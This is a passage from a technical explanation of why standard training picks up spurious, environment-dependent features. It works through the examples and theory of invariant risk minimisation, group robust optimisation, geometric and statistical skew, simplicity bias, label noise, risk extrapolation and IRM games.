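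An assumption about how the parts combine can determine the expected label for the missing pair, (1,1). Suppose the label is a number and each part contributes to it separately, so that $Y = a(x_1) + b(x_2) + \text{noise}$, where the noise averages zero for every pair. The expected value at (1,1) is then the value at (0,1) plus the value at (1,0) minus the value at (0,0). This is a special case of the condition that Christiansen and colleagues impose for inputs outside the support, because an additive function's values on these three pairs determine its value on the fourth. The number of combinations that can be left out of training grows quickly with the number of parts. Three parts with ten possible values each allow 1,000 combinations, but an additive function of them has only 28 free parameters, so its values at 28 well-chosen combinations determine its values at the other 972.

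The saving disappears if the parts interact, as when a drug is harmless alone but dangerous with another. If the training data contain more combinations than the additive model has free parameters, they can reveal interactions among those combinations, but not an interaction that appears only in a missing one. Class labels are again less informative than numbers. Suppose that the class is 1 whenever an additive score is at least zero, and that (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) have classes 0, 1 and 0. Scores of −1, 1 and −1 fit these labels and give the missing pair (1,1) a score of 1, which puts it in class 1. Scores of −1, 1 and −3 also fit them but give (1,1) a score of −1, which puts it in class 0.

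## Why ordinary training absorbs environment-dependent signal

Ordinary training often misses a stable rule even when the training data are enough to identify it. In the simplest cases, this happens because using a spurious feature lowers the average training loss, so any learner that succeeds in minimising that loss will use the feature. Neither the optimiser nor a shortage of data is the cause in these cases.

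### When an effect predicts better than a cause

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrate this with three variables, where $N(0, v)$ stands for Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $v$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1).$$

As in the earlier causal model, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The two training environments differ only in $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. Within an environment, the least-squares prediction of $Y$ from both inputs is

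$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + 1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}\,X_2.$$

Both inputs are in effect noisy readings of $Y$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$ for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$. The best combination weights each reading in inverse proportion to its noise variance.

| Data | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Expected squared error | Error of the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
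| $\sigma^2 = 10$ | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 10 |
| $\sigma^2 = 20$ | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Both, pooled equally | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 15 |

The stable rule has weights 1 and 0. Its training error is 11 times larger in the first environment and 21 times larger in the second, so no method that selects rules by training error alone would choose it.

The pooled rule can fail when the equation for $X_2$ changes. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, raising the variance of the noise in $X_2$ from 1 to 100 increases the pooled rule's squared error to about 88, while the stable rule's error stays at 10. The pooled rule has the lower error until that variance passes about 11. Fixing $X_2$ at one million brings the pooled rule's error close to $10^{12}$. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, and under that assumption only the stable rule has a finite worst-case risk.

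The two-bit version of the coloured-digit task gives the same result for classification. Kamath and colleagues calculate the predictor that ordinary training learns on this task with squared loss and unlimited data. It predicts 0.89 when shape and colour are both $+1$, and $-0.31$ when shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$. Reversing both bits reverses the sign of the prediction. The sign therefore always follows colour, and shape affects only the size.

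This predictor has an average training loss of about 0.22. The invariant rule, which predicts 0.5 or $-0.5$ according to shape, has a loss of 0.375. In the test environment, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed, the first predictor gives the wrong class 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.985. The invariant rule's loss is still 0.375, and a predictor that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.5. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on the actual coloured images did little better than the first predictor, with 17% test accuracy.

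### Minimising the worst training loss

Since the goal is a low worst-case risk, one might minimise the highest risk over the training environments instead of the average. The general form of this robust objective is

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \big(R^e(f) - r_e\big),$$

where the baseline $r_e$ keeps a very noisy environment from dominating the maximum. Group distributionally robust optimisation is a method of this kind.

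Proposition 2 of Arjovsky and colleagues shows why this does not solve the problem. Minimising the maximum is the same as finding the smallest number $M$ such that $R^e(f) - r_e \leq M$ in every training environment. Under standard regularity conditions, a solution of such a constrained problem comes with non-negative multipliers $\lambda_e$, one for each constraint, that satisfy

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \lambda_e \nabla R^e(f) = 0.$$

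The solution is thus a stationary point of a weighted average of the same training risks. Ordinary training with environments of equal size is the special case in which all the weights are equal. The baselines affect the weights but disappear from the gradient because they are constants.

In the three-variable regression, any weighting of the two environments gives the same coefficients as a single environment with $\sigma^2$ between 10 and 20. The weight on $X_2$ therefore lies between 0.91 and 0.95, far from 0, whatever the baselines are. With baselines of zero, the noisier environment always has the higher risk, so the robust solution is the one for $\sigma^2 = 20$. If each baseline is the variance of $Y$ in that environment, as in earlier work, the robust solution is the one for $\sigma^2 = 10$.

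Similarly, every mixture of the two training environments in the two-bit task has a colour noise between 0.1 and 0.2. Shape noise is 0.25, so colour is the more reliable signal under any weighting. This would change if the colours were reversed in one training environment. With colour noise of 0.2 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, weights of 4/7 and 3/7 give a mixture in which colour is right exactly half the time and carries no information. The invariant rule is optimal for that mixture and has the same loss in both environments, so robust training would find it. Robust training can thus protect against shifts between the training environments, but not against the shifts outside them that matter here.

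### When the stable feature is good enough on its own

In both examples the stable feature is noisy, and the spurious feature adds information that the stable one lacks. This does not explain the cow and camel example, where trained networks still rely on backgrounds even though shape alone is enough to tell the animals apart.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, look for the cause in tasks that are as easy as possible. They impose five conditions, each of which excludes a known reason for failure:

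- The invariant features determine the label perfectly.
- Their distribution is the same in every environment.
- Given the label, they are independent of the spurious feature.
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training, $+B$ and $-B$.
- The input lists the invariant and spurious features separately, so the learner does not have to disentangle them.

The simplest such task has one invariant feature, equal to the label ($+1$ or $-1$), and one spurious feature, which has the same sign as the label in a fraction $p$ of the training examples. This gives four kinds of example, like cows and camels on grass and sand. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual classification losses approaches the max-margin classifier if run for long enough. This is the linear classifier with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of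 at least 1 on the correct side.

With weights $w_{inv}$ and $w_{sp}$, the majority examples require $w_{inv} + B w_{sp} \geq 1$ and the minority examples require $w_{inv} - B w_{sp} \geq 1$. Adding the two gives $w_{inv} \geq 1$, so the smallest weights are $w_{inv} = 1$ and $w_{sp} = 0$. The classifier does not use the spurious feature even if only one cow in a million stands on sand, because one such example imposes the same constraint as a thousand. This simplified version of the standard story about cows and camels therefore predicts no failure.

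### Geometric skew

Real images behave differently. Nagarajan and colleagues passed MNIST digits through a fixed random layer, which gave a linear classifier enough features to separate digits 0–4 from 5–9 perfectly. They then added a two-valued spurious feature, varied the share of training examples in which it agreed with the label from 50% to 100%, and completely reversed the relation at test time. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as this share rose, even though the task meets all five conditions.

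"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" traces the failure to the size of the weights. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the weights that a max-margin classifier needs grow with the number of training examples. The paper does not explain this growth, but suggests that larger samples may contain more of the rare, difficult examples. Fitting a small minority group therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset, a gap the paper calls a geometric skew.

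For example, let $B = 1$, and suppose that fitting all the data with invariant features alone requires weights of norm 10, while fitting only the minority requires norm 2 and leaves the majority examples on the correct side. A classifier can then put a weight of 1 on the spurious feature, which gives every majority example the required score of 1. The minority examples start from $-1$, so the invariant part must add 2 to their scores, which requires norm 4. The total norm is $\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2} \approx 4.1$, far below 10.

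We can use the same numbers to calculate how strongly the max-margin classifier must depend on the spurious feature. If that feature has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the invariant part must give every example a score of at least $1 - w$, which requires a norm of at least $10(1 - w)$. Since the max-margin classifier has a norm of at most 4.1, $w$ is at least 0.59. Reversing the spurious feature at test time then lowers a majority example's score by at least 1.18, so majority examples that scored close to 1 in training are misclassified.

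As the minority group shrinks, the lower bound on $w$ approaches 1. An upper bound forces $w$ towards 0 when the minority is about as hard to fit as the whole dataset.

These theorems cover only linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues use the same reasoning to interpret failures of a ResNet, a standard deep image network. When they added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images, with the line's colour correlated with the class only in training, test accuracy fell by 10% or more. In another experiment, most of the training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one. Accuracy fell by 20% or more when all the test photographs had a green tint. The tint was independent of the label, and they attribute the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. The geometric explanation is informal in these cases, since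 nobody computed the bounds for the ResNet.

### Statistical skew

Gradient descent reaches the max-margin classifier only in the limit of training. In the four-point task, that classifier gives the spurious feature no weight, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that gradient descent still gave the feature substantial weight after long training, and more when $p$ was larger.

At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so the first step moves the weights along the average of each input multiplied by its label. This changes the spurious weight by an amount proportional to $2p - 1$. Later steps correct this change, but the gradients shrink along with the loss, so the correction is extremely slow.

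The four-point task has an exact solution for the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss in common use. With $B = 1$, weights that start at zero and training time $t$,

$$w_{sp}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + 2pt}{1 + 2(1-p)t}, \qquad w_{inv}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1-p)t)\big].$$

The spurious weight levels off at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ rather than returning to zero, and its influence fades only because the invariant weight keeps growing like $\ln t$. If the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, this limit is about 1.15. The ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight falls to 0.1 at around $t = 170{,}000$, and halving it again takes 100,000 times as long. Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues extends the $1/\ln t$ rate to all their easy tasks that have no geometric skew.

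The leftover weight on the spurious feature causes no errors in the four-point task, because every kind of example stays on the correct side of the decision boundary throughout. It can cause errors if the spurious feature takes larger values at test than in training, or if some examples have weak invariant features.

To see the effect in neural networks, they separated it from the geometric one. They built a control dataset with no skew by copying each image, with the spurious feature aligned with the label in some copies and opposed to it in others. They then duplicated the aligned images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change which points a classifier has to separate, so any difference must come from the frequencies. At test time they changed both the strength of the spurious feature and its relation to the label. A fully connected network on MNIST and a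 ResNet on CIFAR-10 both lost more accuracy under these changes after training on the duplicated data. The CIFAR-10 networks were not very accurate to begin with, because the dataset contained only 5,000 distinct images.

### Simplicity bias

Neither skew requires the spurious feature to be easier to learn than the stable one. When it is easier, networks can ignore the stable feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the best decision boundary that uses it. A feature whose sign gives the class needs one piece. A "5-slab" feature, along which the two classes alternate in five bands, needs four.

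One of their datasets has 50 features, one simple and 49 complex (5-slab), each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features a trained network uses, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which preserves its distribution but breaks its link to the label. They then measured how well the network's scores still ranked the two classes, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the simple feature reduced this measure to 0.5, while shuffling all 49 complex features together left it at 1.0. The result was the same with 249 complex features, even though networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

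Another version of the test used images with a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet, used only the digit to classify the images. The photographs were not too difficult to classify, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

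All these features predict the training labels perfectly, so the data do not favour the complex ones. More surprisingly, the bias persists when the simple feature is less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each of the others, now with seven bands, was right 100% of the time. Fully connected networks of six sizes reached 94–95% test accuracy, which fell to about 50% when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not help. Training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, which suggests that the networks memorised most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong instead of learning a better feature.

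Shah and colleagues also prove a version for networks with one hidden layer and a dataset with one simple feature, one 3-slab feature and many irrelevant ones. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weight on the simple feature exceeds the weight on the slab feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. This holds even if the classes lie much closer together along the simple feature, so the network does not reach the widest possible margin.

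Simplicity bias can explain failures on real data only to the extent that real spurious features are simple. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that they are. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They propose one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

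Simplicity also depends on how the data represent each feature, as it did with "grue". Arjovsky and colleagues describe a regression in which the causal input needs a coefficient of a million, while an input caused by the label needs a coefficient of a millionth or less. When there are more inputs than examples, a method that prefers small weights will use the input caused by the label. Rescaling the inputs could reverse this preference without changing any causal relation.

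### Label noise

Memorisation also explains why mislabelled examples make the problem worse. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse linear classifiers with so many irrelevant inputs that they can fit any set of training labels. They compare one that uses the invariant features with one that uses the spurious features. Both have to memorise the training examples that their features get wrong, and each memorised example makes the classifier's weights larger.

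Suppose that the invariant features match the true label perfectly, the spurious features match it in a share $\gamma$ of the examples, and noise flips a share $\eta$ of the labels. With $n$ examples, the invariant classifier has to memorise $\eta n$ of them. The spurious classifier has to memorise more, and the difference is

$$n(1 - \gamma)(1 - 2\eta).$$

This difference is the invariant classifier's advantage, and noise reduces it. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and no noise, the invariant classifier memorises no examples and the spurious classifier memorises 10. With 25% noise, they memorise 250 and 255. If the invariant features need larger weights before any memorisation, memorising five fewer examples may not make up for it. Gradient descent, which is biased towards small weights, would then learn the spurious classifier. The advantage grows in proportion to $n$.

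A simulation with these values of $n$ and $\gamma$ and 3,000 irrelevant inputs agreed with the analysis. Without noise, the classifier was almost perfect even on the minority group, where the spurious features point the wrong way. As Qiao and Low raised the noise towards 25%, the error on that group rose much faster than on the majority. Larger training sets reduced both errors.

The evidence from photographs is less clear. Qiao and Low used Waterbirds, where bird type is correlated with a land or water background, and CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender. They divided each dataset into two environments and fine-tuned a ResNet pretrained on a large image collection. Flipping 10% of the training labels lowered ordinary training's accuracy on the worst-performing group from 81.5% to 64.6% on Waterbirds and from 71.7% to 65.4% on CelebA. But label noise does some harm even without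 spurious correlations, so these drops alone do not measure the interaction between the two.

Qiao and Low conjecture that reliance on spurious features is a milder problem in practice than in synthetic tasks. A pretrained network with good features needs fewer training steps, so it has less time to memorise. They also note that gender may be harder to recognise in a photograph than blond hair, in which case a bias towards simple features would favour hair colour, the right feature.

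### When ordinary training is enough

"Invariant Risk Minimization" (Arjovsky et al.) presents the case for ordinary training in its closing dialogue. If some available rule makes no errors in any environment, looking for a rule with no training errors is a sensible way to find it. Each new environment can only rule out wrong rules, and with enough environments the remaining rules agree with the right one wherever the training environments have support. This approach doesn't need environment labels, but according to the dialogue it would need data from "lots of environments".

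The first condition fails when the inputs do not contain enough information to determine the label, as in the three-variable regression and the coloured-digit task. It also fails when the model is too limited to compute the label. For example, no linear rule can compute $Y = X^2$. The condition holds approximately for photographs labelled by human annotators. Qiao and Low tested how much it matters by varying the label noise in the coloured-digit task. With almost no noise, when shape was nearly enough to determine the label, ordinary training did about as well as methods that use environment labels. With more noise, it did much worse than those methods. However, Qiao and Low chose the final models using a small sample from the test distribution, which a learner would not normally have.

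The second condition is how often the spurious feature disagrees with the label in the training data. The theorems of Nagarajan and colleagues support the reply here, because linear classifiers do not fail on their easy tasks once both skews are gone, and a balanced pool has neither. Varied environments can provide that balance. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 10% of the time in another of equal size, it is uninformative in the pool, and ordinary training does not produce a model that relies on it, even when shape is noisy. Environments at 80% and 90%, as in the coloured-digit task, leave the correlation in place regardless of how much data comes from each. Qiao and Low hypothesise that having many environments may also help because exploiting a different spurious feature in each would take a more complicated rule than the invariant one.

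Experiments by Shah and colleagues show that the two conditions may not be enough. In their dataset with the 95% feature, an error-free rule existed, the training data contained many exceptions to the simple feature, and the networks could learn the better features when the simple one was absent. Gradient descent nevertheless produced a network that misclassified about 5% of new examples from the training distribution. The reply therefore holds only if the optimiser also finds the right rule. These experiments date from 2020 and used small networks and artificial features, so they show that the optimiser can fail to find it, but not how often this happens in current models.

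## How invariant risk minimisation turns invariance into a training objective

Ordinary training and worst-case training both judge a rule by its training losses alone, so neither can prefer a less accurate rule because it is more stable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) restricts the choice to stable rules first. Arjovsky and colleagues split a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. (They use the word "classifier" even when the label is a number.) The combined predictor $w \circ \Phi$ is invariant if the same $w$ is the best possible choice on top of $\Phi$ in every environment:

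$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e.$$

For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for regression and classification, the best prediction is the expected label given the features. The definition therefore requires $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$ to be the same in every environment where the feature value $h$ can occur. A value that occurs in only one environment is unconstrained.

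The two-bit version of the coloured-digit task has four obvious representations. This table gives the expected label when the bits that the representation keeps are $+1$:

| The representation keeps | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colour | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A representation that keeps only shape is invariant, but so is one that discards all information about the input. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk.

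Many domain adaptation methods instead look for features whose distribution is the same in every environment. In the three-variable regression of the previous section, such a method would reject the causal input $X_1$, because its variance differs between environments. Matching feature distributions also forces errors when label frequencies differ. Suppose 50% of the labels are 1 in one environment and 90% in another. If the features have the same distribution in both, a classifier that uses them predicts 1 equally often in both, so its two error rates sum to at least 40%.

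### A penalty for the constraint

Written as an optimisation problem, IRM is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

This problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. To check whether the constraints hold, a direct method would have to find the best classifier in every environment again after each change to $\Phi$, and training a network changes $\Phi$ many times.

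Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty. They minimise the sum over environments of $R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e)$, where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy.

The obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier. For a linear classifier with squared error, that best classifier has a formula,

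$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\big].$$

The three-variable regression shows what goes wrong. Let $\Phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$, so that $c$ controls how much of the spurious input $X_2$ the representation keeps, and let $w = (1, 0)$. The invariant solution is $c = 0$. In the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best weight on $X_2$ is 0.91, so the best weight on $c\,X_2$ is $0.91/c$, which grows without limit as $c$ shrinks. The squared distance between $w$ and the best weights is $0.83\,(1 + 1/c^2)$ for every non-zero $c$, but it drops to zero at $c = 0$.

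| $c$ | Squared distance to the best classifier | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent on the distance would move away from the invariant solution, since the penalty gets larger the closer $c$ comes to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues found that even heavy regularisation of the least-squares fit does not repair this. (They describe the distance as approaching zero for large $c$, but in this example it levels off at 0.83.)

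The explosion comes from inverting a matrix that is close to singular. The formula for $w^e_\Phi$ is the solution of the normal equations, and one can check how badly $w$ violates those equations without solving them:

$$D_{lin}(w, \Phi, e) = \Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big] w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\big] \Big\|^2.$$

This is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in environment $e$. In the example it equals $100c^2$, which falls smoothly to zero with $c$, as the last column of the table shows.

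### Why the classifier must be fixed

A learner can make the new penalty, $D_{lin}$, arbitrarily small without becoming any more invariant. For example, multiplying the features by 0.01 and the classifier's weights by 100 divides $D_{lin}$ by 10,000 but leaves every prediction unchanged.

Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$ in advance. In principle this loses no generality, because the opposite change to the features can undo any invertible change to the classifier. Training then searches only for a representation on which the chosen $w$ is optimal in every training environment.

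More surprisingly, the fixed classifier can be the single number 1, with $\Phi$ producing the whole prediction. Their Theorem 4 justifies this for linear models with convex, differentiable risks. If $v$ is the vector of weights that the predictor as a whole gives to the inputs, then $v$ is an invariant predictor for some representation if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

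The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the predictions grow by the same factor. The condition therefore means that scaling the predictions up or down would not lower the risk in any environment.

One half of the proof is immediate, because rescaling cannot improve a classifier that is optimal in an environment. For the converse, suppose that the condition holds. Then $v$ is perpendicular to the gradient of every environment's risk at $v$, so a linear representation can discard all the gradient directions and still keep $v$. Within this representation, $v$ is optimal in every environment.

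For the three-variable regression with squared error, the condition becomes

$$\sigma^2\,(v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2) + v_2^2 = 0.$$

With one environment, an ellipse of weights satisfies this equation. With two values of $\sigma^2$, both the bracket and $v_2^2$ must be zero, which leaves only $v = (0,0)$ and $v = (1,0)$. The first always predicts zero and has risks of 20 and 40. IRM selects the second, which is the causal rule, because its risks are lower, at 10 and 20.

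### IRMv1

The normal equations state that the gradient of the squared error is zero at the best classifier, so $D_{lin}$ is, up to a constant factor, the squared length of that gradient. The same idea works for any convex loss. This leads to IRMv1, the practical version of IRM:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big).$$

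Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier, fixed at 1, applied to every output. The penalty needs only one derivative per environment, with no inner optimisation.

The two-bit task shows why $\lambda$ has to be large. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative for the predictor that ordinary training learns is about 0.042 in the first environment and −0.042 in the second, because its predictions are slightly too confident where colour is less reliable and slightly too cautious where it is more reliable. The squares of these derivatives sum to only 0.0036, while the total risk is 0.44 for this predictor and 0.75 for the invariant one, so the invariant predictor has the lower objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 87. In the sample code Arjovsky and colleagues published for a version of the three-variable regression, the penalty has 100,000 times the weight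 of the risk.

Networks train on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data, and squaring the gradient from one mini-batch gives too high an estimate on average. The square includes the sampling noise, which is positive even when the true gradient is zero. IRMv1 instead draws two independent mini-batches from the same environment and multiplies their gradients:

$$\hat D_e = g_e^{(1)} \cdot g_e^{(2)}.$$

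The noise in the two factors is independent, so their product averages to the square of the true gradient, although a single estimate can be negative.

The smooth penalty does not make the problem convex. In the three-variable regression, both $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ satisfy the condition, but the point halfway between them does not. With squared error and more inputs, the solutions for each environment form an ellipsoid, and the intersection of these ellipsoids can have several separate pieces, one of which contains the useless solution $v = 0$. The result of training therefore depends on where it starts.

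IRMv1 also imposes a weaker condition than the original definition. An invariant network whose outputs are expected labels would satisfy $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = h$ for every output $h$. With squared error, a zero gradient means only that $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)(\Phi(X^e) - Y^e)] = 0$, which is one equation per environment, and errors at different outputs can cancel in it. For example, a network that outputs zero everywhere satisfies this equation even if the average label differs between environments. The risk term would normally rule that network out. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether other non-invariant predictors can keep both the risk and the penalty low, and later work found that some do.

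### The first experiments

On the coloured-digit images, Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 loses almost 17 points of training accuracy and gains almost 50 points of test accuracy. Its test accuracy is within about six points of that of a network given no colour information, although nothing in IRMv1's training identifies colour as the spurious feature.

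"Invariant Risk Minimization" also plots the share of examples with label 1 against the network's output, separately for each environment. The curves would coincide for an invariant network. The curves for IRMv1 were closer together than those for ordinary training, but they still differed at extreme outputs, where there were few examples. The paper suggests that this shortage may make small differences hard to detect and remove.

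Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a method that matches the distribution of the network's outputs within each class could in principle do as well as IRM on this task, because the mix of digits and the frequency of each label are the same in all environments. Such a method would fail if the mix of digits changed.

A second experiment extended the three-variable regression to ten causal and ten non-causal inputs, with three training environments of 1,000 examples each. In some of its eight set-ups, a hidden variable influenced both the inputs and the label, and in some, the learner received only a scrambled mixture of the inputs. IRMv1 estimated the causal weights with less error than ordinary training in all eight, usually by orders of magnitude. It was also more accurate than invariant causal prediction, which tended to reject true causes.

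### What the theory guarantees

Low training risk and invariance across the training environments are useful only if the invariance extends to new environments. For linear regression, Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues gives conditions under which it does. The theorem assumes that the label is a linear function of hidden features $Z_1$ plus zero-mean noise independent of $Z_1$. The input $X$ is a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other features $Z_2$, and some linear map can recover $Z_1$ from $X$. The features $Z_2$ may be correlated with $Z_1$ and with the noise in any way.

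Let $d$ be the number of input variables and $r$ the rank of the representation, the number of independent directions it keeps. If there are more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments and they differ enough from one another, a predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all environments.

The proof is a dimension count. For a candidate other than the true rule to be invariant, the representation must map a particular vector from each environment to zero. The diversity condition requires these vectors to span more than $d - r$ dimensions, but a representation of rank $r$ maps only a $(d - r)$-dimensional subspace to zero, so no wrong candidate can be invariant. Redundant environments, such as two random halves of one dataset, violate the condition, but the sets of input covariances that violate it have measure zero among all possible sets.

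Unlike the corresponding theorem for invariant causal prediction, this one does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph over the inputs or particular kinds of intervention. But the number of environments it requires can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, which is impractical for images.

The 2019 paper gives no such guarantee for nonlinear models. Ideally, each environment's penalty would remove one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, so that enough varied environments would leave only the right one. Arjovsky and colleagues report that they could not formulate a suitable diversity condition and prove that it almost always holds. The success with coloured digits, which needed only two environments, is therefore an empirical finding that the linear theorem does not explain. Arjovsky's December 2019 thesis adds some results on nonlinear predictors.

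### Risk extrapolation

Several later methods keep the aim of IRM but compare a different quantity across environments. The simplest one compares the risks. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, extend worst-case training by allowing negative weights in the mixture of training environments:

$$\max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\ \lambda_e \geq \lambda_{min}} \ \sum_{e} \lambda_e R^e(f).$$

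With $\lambda_{min} = 0$ this is ordinary worst-case training. A negative value extends the differences between the training environments beyond the range they cover.

In the two-bit task, this extension reaches the test environment exactly, because the colour noise there is a combination of the two training values: $0.9 = 8 \times 0.2 - 7 \times 0.1$. The joint distribution of the bits depends linearly on colour noise, so any rule's test risk is eight times its risk in the first environment minus seven times its risk in the second. The colour rule therefore has a test error of 90%, while the shape rule has 25%, the same as in training. Even with $\lambda_{min} = -1$, the objective is lower for the shape rule (0.25) than for the colour rule (0.3).

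Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler, more stable and more effective. It penalises the variance of the training risks:

$$\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big).$$

This version, V-REx, may have to raise the risk in the easiest environment to bring it closer to the risks in the others. On the coloured digits, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy using the same settings as the IRM experiment except for the penalty. That is close to IRMv1's 66.9%, but according to the caption, some of these results came from tuning on the test set.

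V-REx adds some protection against covariate shift. When only the mix of inputs changes, the full input already gives an invariant predictor, so the IRM constraint has no effect, but the risks can still differ between environments, and V-REx penalises those differences. In versions of the coloured-digit task where the mix of classes, digits or shades also varied between training environments, V-REx did better than IRMv1, but neither was reliable when the imbalance was severe. In a search over 340 random settings under severe imbalance, IRMv1 never beat chance, and V-REx beat it in only 2% to 24% of trials.

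Equal risks can also identify causes. Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, a predictor must use the causal coefficients if its squared error is the same under three different interventions on each input. For any other predictor, the risk is a quadratic function of the value an intervention gives an input, so at most two different values can produce the same risk.

That theorem assumes the label is equally noisy in every environment. In the three-variable regression the noise differs between environments, and V-REx fails. The causal rule has risks of 10 and 20, with a variance of 25. The spurious rule that ordinary training learns has risks of about 0.92 and 0.96, so it does better on both terms of the objective. Krueger and colleagues confirm that their method does poorly on tasks of this kind and that IRM succeeds. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*,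 object that V-REx lacked a theoretical account of what its penalty does. They propose a slightly modified penalty, with a theory-based way to choose its weight.

### IRM games

IRMv1 gains its simplicity by fixing a linear classifier. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, avoid this restriction by giving each environment a classifier $w^e$ of its own. All environments predict with the average of these classifiers,

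$$w^{av} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{tr}|} \sum_{e} w^e,$$

and each adjusts only its own contribution to lower its own risk $R^e(w^{av} \circ \Phi)$. The outcome they look for is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no environment can lower its risk by changing its contribution alone.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted. Each environment can move the average to any permitted classifier by changing its own contribution, so at equilibrium the average must already be the best classifier for every environment. For example, if one of two environments contributes a weight of 0.8 and the best average for the other is 0.5, the other contributes 0.2.

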